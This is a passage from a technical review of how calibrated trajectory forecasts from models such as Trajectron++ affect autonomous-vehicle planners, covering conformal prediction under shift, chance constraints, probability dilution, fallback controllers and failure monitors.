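Exchangeability also fails when the new regions change how the ego vehicle drives. Suppose the calibration cases come from a cautious vehicle that lets everyone else go first. Other drivers rarely have to react to it, and 95 per cent of them end up within 2 m of their predicted positions. A planner that relies on the 2 m regions will enter gaps that the cautious vehicle avoided. Some drivers then brake hard, and the radius that contains 95 per cent of drivers grows to 3 m. If the errors are Gaussian, the 2 m regions now contain only 74 per cent of them.

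Recalibrating on the new traffic gives 3 m regions. These make the planner cautious again, so recalibrating on the next recordings may give 2 m regions. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) is about conformal prediction in such interactive systems.

One reply is to build in a margin for change. Long and colleagues assume that at most a share ρ of the new cases can be completely different from the calibration cases, and that the remaining scores grow by at most η. For coverage of 1 − α with confidence 1 − β, their threshold is the calibration score at the level

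$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}+\rho,$$

plus η. With 685 cases, a 95 per cent target and 90 per cent confidence, the level is already 99.1 per cent before adding ρ. Less than 1 per cent of the cases may then change arbitrarily before the formula runs out of scores. In their test with images, ordinary conformal sets with a 90 per cent target covered 87 per cent under the mildest added noise and 50 per cent under the strongest. The robust sets held their guarantee at the two mildest of five levels.

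*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal regions to plan among other moving agents, and reports valid safety coverage under several kinds of shift. The tests were run in ORCA, a simulator whose agents follow programmed avoidance rules, so the size of the shift is easier to bound than it would be with human drivers.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) needs no such bound. After each forecast, it adjusts the miss rate used to choose the next region:

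$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where α is the target miss rate and $m_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so 19 hits cancel one miss. Whatever the traffic does, the average miss rate after T forecasts is within 0.96/(0.01 T) of the target. That is a useless 10 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and about 1 point after 10,000.

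At five forecasts per second, 10,000 forecasts span 33 minutes. The guarantee can hold even if the misses are concentrated in one minute, as long as the rest of the drive has few enough. The outcome of a 3-second forecast is also unknown until 3 seconds later, so if a car cuts in unexpectedly, the regions widen only after it has left one of them.

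## What miscalibration does to a planner

The planner receives a forecast as regions or probabilities that limit where the ego vehicle may drive. A region that is too small lets the vehicle pass too close to others, while one that is too large closes a gap the vehicle could safely have used. The harm from a given error in the spread depends on how the planner uses the forecast.

### From an ellipse to a keep-out zone

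A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision, for instance to 5 per cent at each time step. Shah and colleagues build one into a model predictive controller, a planner that optimises the ego vehicle's path over the next few seconds, carries out the first step and then starts again with new forecasts. Around the mean μ of each mode they draw the ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with probability p:

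$$(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) \le \beta, \qquad \beta = -2\ln(1-p).$$

For p = 0.95 the ellipse reaches 2.45 standard deviations from the mean. Two cars that face the same way collide when their centres are within one car length along the road and one car width across it. The planner therefore enlarges the ellipse by a rectangle of that size and keeps the ego vehicle's centre outside the enlarged zone.

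Suppose the ego vehicle is about to overtake another car, both cars are 1.9 m wide, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction. If the planner keeps a margin of 2.45 standard deviations, the cars' centres must be 1.9 + 2.45 × 0.5 = 3.1 m apart while they are side by side, which is possible with lanes 3.5 m wide. If the standard deviation is above 0.65 m, the required distance exceeds 3.5 m, so the ego vehicle can't use the middle of the next lane and has to stay behind.

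Multiplying the covariance by α multiplies the ellipse's axes by √α and leaves the rectangle unchanged. If a model predicts a covariance of 0.5 m² when the correct value is 0.25 m², its standard deviation is 0.71 m instead of 0.5 m, which is enough to rule out this overtaking manoeuvre.

Overconfidence makes the planner leave too little room. If the forecast gives a standard deviation of 0.5 m but the true value is 1 m, the ego vehicle overtakes at 3.1 m, and the other car has an 11 per cent probability of drifting far enough to hit it.

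With a correct forecast, the collision probability at 3.1 m is only 0.7 per cent, although the constraint permits 5 per cent. The ellipse allows for errors in every direction, but only an error towards the ego vehicle can cause a collision. A separation of 2.7 m would be enough in this example, although Shah and colleagues call their zone the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability. The extra distance gives some protection against miscalibration, since the true standard deviation can be 49 per cent larger than predicted before the risk exceeds 5 per cent.

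The rectangle can also be too narrow, even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, because it is sized for two vehicles facing the same way. If a car 4.5 m long crosses at a right angle, a collision is possible when the centres are up to 3.2 m apart sideways, rather than 1.9 m.

### Five vehicles and ten steps

Limiting the risk from one vehicle at one step does little to limit the risk over a whole plan. With five vehicles and ten steps, the planner avoids 50 ellipses per mode, and each vehicle has a 5 per cent chance of leaving its ellipse at each step. The union bound on the chance that any vehicle leaves an ellipse adds these probabilities without assuming anything about how the events are related. It gives 250 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The chance that every vehicle stays inside its ellipses throughout would be 7.7 per cent if all 50 events were independent, and 95 per cent if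 they always happened together.

Guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage over the whole plan requires 99.9 per cent coverage from each ellipse, which makes it 52 per cent wider than a 95 per cent ellipse. The ego vehicle could then overtake only if the standard deviation were below 0.43 m. The planner would also depend on the tail of the distribution, where calibration is hardest to check.

In practice the risk is lower than the union bound, because most vehicles that leave their ellipses don't move towards the ego vehicle, and the planner has new forecasts before it reaches the later steps. The safety of the drive therefore comes partly from replanning, which the stated 95 per cent does not measure.

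### Every mode counts the same

Shah and colleagues compute a separate plan for each mode and require only that all the plans begin with the same action. Each plan avoids the ellipses of its own mode. The mode probabilities weight the plans' penalties, such as the penalty for distance from the intended route, but they do not appear in the collision constraint, so a mode with a probability of 0.1 per cent restricts the first action just as much as one with 90 per cent.

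Giving full weight to every latent value with nonzero probability protects the planner when the forecaster gives a real manoeuvre too little probability. But poorly trained latent values also get full weight, because their probability never falls to exactly zero. If one of them places a car in the ego vehicle's lane, the ego vehicle may brake for a future that almost never happens.

A planner could instead divide the permitted risk among the modes. Suppose the model predicts that a car will go straight with probability 0.98 and turn with probability 0.02, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The planner can ignore the turn if it raises the coverage for "straight" to 96.9 per cent, because 0.98 × 3.1 per cent plus 2 per cent is 5 per cent. The ellipse on the road ahead grows by 8 per cent, and the planner can use the side street. But if the car actually turns one time in ten, the collision risk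 can reach about 13 per cent. This planner therefore needs calibrated mode probabilities, which the usual coverage tests do not check.

Separate plans also assume that the ego vehicle will know the mode by the second step, 0.3 or 0.8 seconds later in this study. Each plan uses the same mode number for every vehicle. With 25 modes and five vehicles, the planner considers only 25 of the 9.8 million possible combinations, although Trajectron++ draws each vehicle's mode independently.

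Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian, which drops the separate modes, is worse for the planner. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) tests both, using paths sampled from Trajectron++ on nuScenes, and none of its planners found a permitted path with the single Gaussian. The study measured how often plans broke their limits using new predictions from the same Trajectron++ model rather than what the vehicles did, so the result shows whether a plan respects the forecast and would be the same if the forecast were badly miscalibrated.

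### Closed-loop scores on nuPlan

Shah and colleagues compared three forecasters in nuPlan's simulator, where the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle: Trajectron++, the related model HAICU, and a constant-velocity rule with a fixed spread. Each supplied predictions to the same planner, which looked ten steps ahead. The score combines progress, comfort and safety, and higher is better. Time to collision is calculated assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed. The margins are standard errors.

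| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3-second horizon* | | | |
| Score | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Progress, relative to a human driver | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| Time to collision | 0.9 ± 0.6 s | 1.4 ± 0.6 s | 0.7 ± 0.4 s |
| *8-second horizon* | | | |
| Score | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress, relative to a human driver | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
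| Time to collision | 1.2 ± 0.4 s | 2.5 ± 0.7 s | 1.7 ± 0.8 s |

At 3 seconds, the differences in score were within the margins of error. At 8 seconds, Trajectron++ clearly did worse than HAICU, by 3.3 standard errors if the errors are independent, and probably worse than the constant-velocity rule. HAICU's lead over the constant-velocity rule was only 1.2 standard errors.

The researchers conclude that the quality of the predicted distribution, measured by likelihood and entropy, matters more for planning than path accuracy. HAICU's results support this, since it had the best likelihood and the largest path errors at 8 seconds. But the constant-velocity rule outscored Trajectron++ despite having by far the worst likelihood, which does not fit the conclusion. Expected calibration error explains the planning scores even less well, since it was 0.13 for both learned models at 8 seconds, where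 their scores differed most.

The size of the ellipses may also explain the difference in scores. Based on the average entropies, a typical 95 per cent ellipse at 8 seconds has a radius of about 5.9 m for Trajectron++, 2.3 m for HAICU and 0.35 m for constant velocity. The ego vehicle made more progress when the ellipses were smaller. An ellipse with a radius of 5.9 m around a car blocks the lanes on both sides of it. At 3 seconds, all three radii are between 0.35 and 0.5 m, and the scores overlap.

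The planner also projects the forecast of the ego vehicle's own path onto the route and uses the result as the path to follow. Replacing the forecaster therefore changes both the path the ego vehicle tries to follow and the constraint on what it must avoid, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested other forecasters and planners and also found that lower prediction error does not always lead to better driving. Driving quality also depends on whether successive forecasts are consistent and whether the forecaster suits the planner. In some cases, driving was as good or better when the forecaster had up to 86 per cent fewer parameters than the full version.

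### Scaling the predicted covariance

To test the effect of the spread alone, Shah and colleagues multiplied every predicted covariance by a factor α before passing it to the planner. The covariance enters their planner only through the collision constraint, so this is exactly equivalent to keeping the forecast and changing the required coverage. If the original level is p, the new one is

$$p_\alpha = 1-(1-p)^{\alpha}.$$

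The third column below gives this level for p = 0.95, as an illustration.

| α | Axes multiplied by | Equivalent coverage | Score, Trajectron++ | Score, HAICU | Progress, Trajectron++ | Progress, HAICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 53% | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 | 63% | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 78% | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
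| 1 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 99.8% | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 99.99% | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 99.999% | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.24 | above 99.999% | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Wider ellipses seem to have hurt both planners by a similar amount. The average score falls from 0.58 for the four smallest factors to 0.48 for the four largest with Trajectron++, and from 0.74 to 0.66 with HAICU. Neighbouring values overlap, but both drops are about two and a half standard errors. These scores don't support the researchers' contrast between a predictable response for HAICU and erratic behaviour for Trajectron++, with "no clear monotonic trend in any metric".

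HAICU's small gain at α = 1/3 is also weak evidence that its forecasts are too cautious. The unscaled score is 0.73 in this test but 0.79 in the main comparison, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Scaling is equivalent to choosing another coverage level, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could score best at α = 1/3 with an overly cautious planner. This planner is overly cautious because it counts every mode fully and excludes errors that point away from the ego vehicle.

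Their description of Trajectron++ does fit its progress, which hardly changed with α. This also weakens the explanation based on ellipse size. At α = 1/4 the typical Trajectron++ ellipse shrinks to a radius of about 3 m, close to HAICU's unscaled 2.3 m, but the score is still 0.58 compared with 0.73, so something other than the spread was holding the vehicle back. In one example they show, Trajectron++ misses a following car's right turn altogether, and scaling the ellipse cannot correct its position.

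A more direct test would be to correct the forecasts using held-out data and run the planner at the same coverage level before and after the correction. The pedestrian experiments in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* come closer to this because they change the training loss. In those experiments, modest improvements in calibration brought no noticeable gain in planning.

### Limiting the collision risk directly

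Instead of avoiding an ellipse, a planner can compute the probability of a collision along each candidate path. This changes what underconfidence does. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian collide when their centres are within 0.8 m of each other, and the forecast is centred exactly where the robot is about to go. For a circular Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the collision probability is

$$1-e^{-0.8^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

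which is 39 per cent for σ = 0.8 m but only 2 per cent for σ = 4 m. Above σ = 2.5 m the path satisfies a 5 per cent limit although it leads straight to the pedestrian's most likely position. Researchers call this probability dilution. If the pedestrian's expected position is 2 m to the side, the risk first rises with the spread, to about 6 per cent at σ = 1.4 m, and then falls to 1.8 per cent at 4 m. With an ellipse constraint, by contrast, a wider forecast always closes off more space.

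Serfling and colleagues studied these effects in a simulated corridor 6 m wide and 40 m long, where a small wheeled robot had to travel 36 m among walking pedestrians. Their planner samples 400 control sequences, each covering the next 2 seconds, and estimates the collision probability at every step from 20,000 random points. It adds this risk to each sequence's penalty score and combines the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower scores. The pedestrian forecasts were single Gaussians from a constant-speed model, so the experiment did not test Trajectron++ or any mixture.

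The pedestrian forecasts and the robot's estimate of its own position were deliberately made either overconfident or underconfident, and each combination was run at least 100 times. The table shows the results for the densest of three scenes. All columns except the success rate are averages over successful runs.

| Forecasts | Robot's position | Reached the goal | Travel time | Mean predicted risk | Steps within collision distance |
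|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 88% | 47 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47% | 47 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95% | 57 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67% | 47 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

With overconfident forecasts, the robot was too close to someone more than 50 times as often as predicted. It is less clear whether overconfidence made these violations more frequent. Across the three scenes and both settings for the robot's position, overconfident forecasts led to more violations than underconfident ones in four of six comparisons and to fewer in the other two.

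Combining underconfident forecasts with an overconfident position estimate made the robot slow and hesitant, which Serfling and colleagues relate to the "freezing robot" problem. It took 20 per cent longer than with overconfident forecasts in the densest scene, and 35 per cent longer in the medium-density scene. However, it didn't freeze, and it reached the goal more often than with the default settings, which had a success rate of 78 per cent.

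When both sources were underconfident, the robot sped up again, the predicted risk halved and the success rate fell to 67 per cent. The researchers attribute this to dilution, but their method of estimating risk may have contributed. It draws random points from a box that extends only 0.4 m beyond the candidate paths, so when the robot's position is very uncertain, it leaves out much of the area the robot might occupy. If the standard deviation is 0.4 m and the pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the published formula gives only about 37 per cent of the true risk at the first step. In all six comparisons, the predicted risk fell when the position estimate became less confident, whichever forecasts the robot used.

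The hard limit on risk is also unclear. One formula caps the collision probability at 5 per cent, while another rejects a path only if its collision probability is above 95 per cent. If the program uses the second, the limit almost never applies, and the predicted risk affects the robot only through the planner's cost function. The experiment still shows that inflating every covariance is not a safe default for this kind of planner.

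### Warnings with a bounded miss rate

Some uses of a forecast need much less than a calibrated distribution. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to get too close. They ran Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Lyft data and reduced each forecast to one number, the predicted distance to the ego vehicle. This measure counted road users ahead of the vehicle as closer than those beside it.

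The method uses only past cases that were unsafe. With 50 such cases, the system gives no warning only if the new predicted distance is larger than at least 49 of the 50 past predictions. If the new case is also unsafe and exchangeable with the others, the chance of a missed warning is 2/51, or 3.9 per cent, by the same counting argument as in split conformal prediction. Keeping this chance below 5 per cent requires at least 20 unsafe cases; with fewer, the system has to warn every time.

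The warnings depend only on the order of the predicted distances, so halving all the distances would have no effect. The bound on the miss rate holds even when the score is useless, as Luo and colleagues showed with a robot that picks up objects. With the original network's predictions, the system missed 5 per cent of failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11 per cent of successful ones. When random numbers replaced the predictions, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but false alarms rose to between 90 and 95 per cent. A better forecaster therefore reduces false alarms rather than misses. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was well below 1 per cent with 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration.

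The bound still holds if the training data contain a larger or smaller share of unsafe cases than ordinary driving does, because only unsafe cases set the threshold. But it applies to the average miss rate over all unsafe cases, so the system could miss far more of them in rain than in dry weather. Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face two unsafe situations, and more to a company with a large fleet.

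### Fallback controllers

In their tutorial on this family of models, Ivanovic and colleagues suggest placing a safety controller beneath the planner in case the forecast is wrong. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) tested such a controller on a full-scale car in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. Their planner was Schmerling and colleagues' early lane-swapping model, a predecessor of Trajectron++.

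The controller uses no forecast. Before driving, a program computes a value V for every relative position, heading and speed of two cars. V is zero or negative if the other driver, acting as badly as possible, could force a collision whatever the ego vehicle did. On the road, the car follows its planned path until V drops to a small margin, 0.05 in the reported trials. From then on, it may only use steering and throttle commands $u_R$ that satisfy

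$$\min_{u_H}\ \nabla V(x)^\top f(x,u_R,u_H) \ge 0,$$

where f describes how the relative state x changes and $u_H$ is the other driver's action. V then cannot fall, even against the worst action. Among the permitted commands, the controller picks the ones that stay closest to the plan. It does this 100 times a second, while the planner updates about three times a second.

In the trials, a person steered a virtual car carelessly into the path of the real one. A controller that only followed the plan did not react. One that switched to the strongest possible evasive action took the car far out of its lane, and the combined controller swerved less. V became negative for a time with all three, although in theory the switching and combined controllers should have prevented this. Leung and colleagues attribute this to differences between the modelled car and the real one. In some faster trials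 the combined controller took the car completely out of its lane, so they added a constraint for a wall at the roadside.

The calculation covers only one other car, yet it has seven dimensions and took about 70 hours on a coarse grid of ten million points, so extending it to several cars at once is impractical. Preparing for the other car's worst action also means intervening when nothing is wrong. The same kind of analysis flagged 24 per cent of harmless cases when used as an alarm in the nuPlan simulator.

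### Forecast failures that matter to the plan

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes an alarm meant to flag only those Trajectron++ failures that endanger the ego vehicle. For example, if a car predicted to go straight turns into the ego vehicle's lane, the plan becomes dangerous, whereas a turn away from the lane makes the forecast just as wrong but does no harm.

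One monitor samples future paths, computes the planner's cost for each, and raises an alarm if the actual cost later turns out to be higher than nearly all of the predicted costs. The test used 2,568 forecast periods from nuPlan, of which people had labelled 3.5 per cent as harmful failures. At its best setting, the monitor missed 8 per cent of the harmful failures and flagged 8 per cent of the other cases. An alarm based on the likelihood of the true path missed 25 per cent and flagged 46 per cent. Because harmful failures are so rare, only about three in ten alarms would be correct even with the better monitor.

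The best setting flagged a failure when the actual cost fell in roughly the top 35 per cent of the predicted costs. If the predicted costs were calibrated, each comparison would be flagged about 35 per cent of the time. The monitor compared costs for every vehicle at every step, yet it flagged only about 11 per cent of the periods, so the predicted costs were usually too high. Forecasts that are too wide could cause this, as could replanning, which lets the ego vehicle avoid costs that the forecast included.

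Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure harm by regret. After each drive they ask how well the planner could have done had it known what the others would do:

$$\mathrm{Regret} = \max_{a} P(a \mid \text{others' actual paths}) - P(\hat a \mid \text{others' actual paths}).$$

Here $\hat a$ is the action the planner took, and P is higher for actions that better serve the planner's goals. A test of this used AgentFormer, another forecaster, in 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. Of the 20 drives with the highest regret, only about seven were among the 20 with the largest displacement errors. One large error came from a distant car that the model kept predicting would change lanes.

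They then retrained part of the forecaster on 20 drives at a time. In held-out high-regret drives, the collision cost fell from 10.8 to 7.2 after training on random drives and to 3.8 after training on the drives with the highest regret. The final prediction errors on the held-out drives were nearly the same, at 2.10 and 2.01 m respectively. This supports the view that a few errors matter much more than the rest, although only three of the held-out drives had high regret.

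Coverage averaged over all vehicles can hide those few errors. If 20 of 1,000 cars cut in front of the ego vehicle, the 95 per cent regions can miss all 20 and still cover 95 per cent of the cars. A planner would be safer with a forecaster that covered the cut-ins and missed 80 parked or distant cars, even with only 92 per cent coverage.

But regret is known only afterwards, and a planner has to decide now whether to leave room for a cut-in. For that it needs a calibrated probability that the cut-in will happen. Farid and colleagues' monitor also depends on calibrated probabilities, because it compares the actual cost with the predicted costs. When Nakamura and colleagues applied the monitor to simulated traffic that differed from the forecaster's training data, it flagged every drive.

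The two views are compatible if calibration is measured on a quantity such as the collision risk or the planner's cost, in the scenes where that quantity limits the plan. The warning system of Luo and colleagues comes closest to this, since its bound applies only to the dangerous cases, and it does not require Trajectron++ to be calibrated. The closed-loop comparison of Trajectron++ and HAICU instead measured the calibration of positions, averaged over all vehicles.
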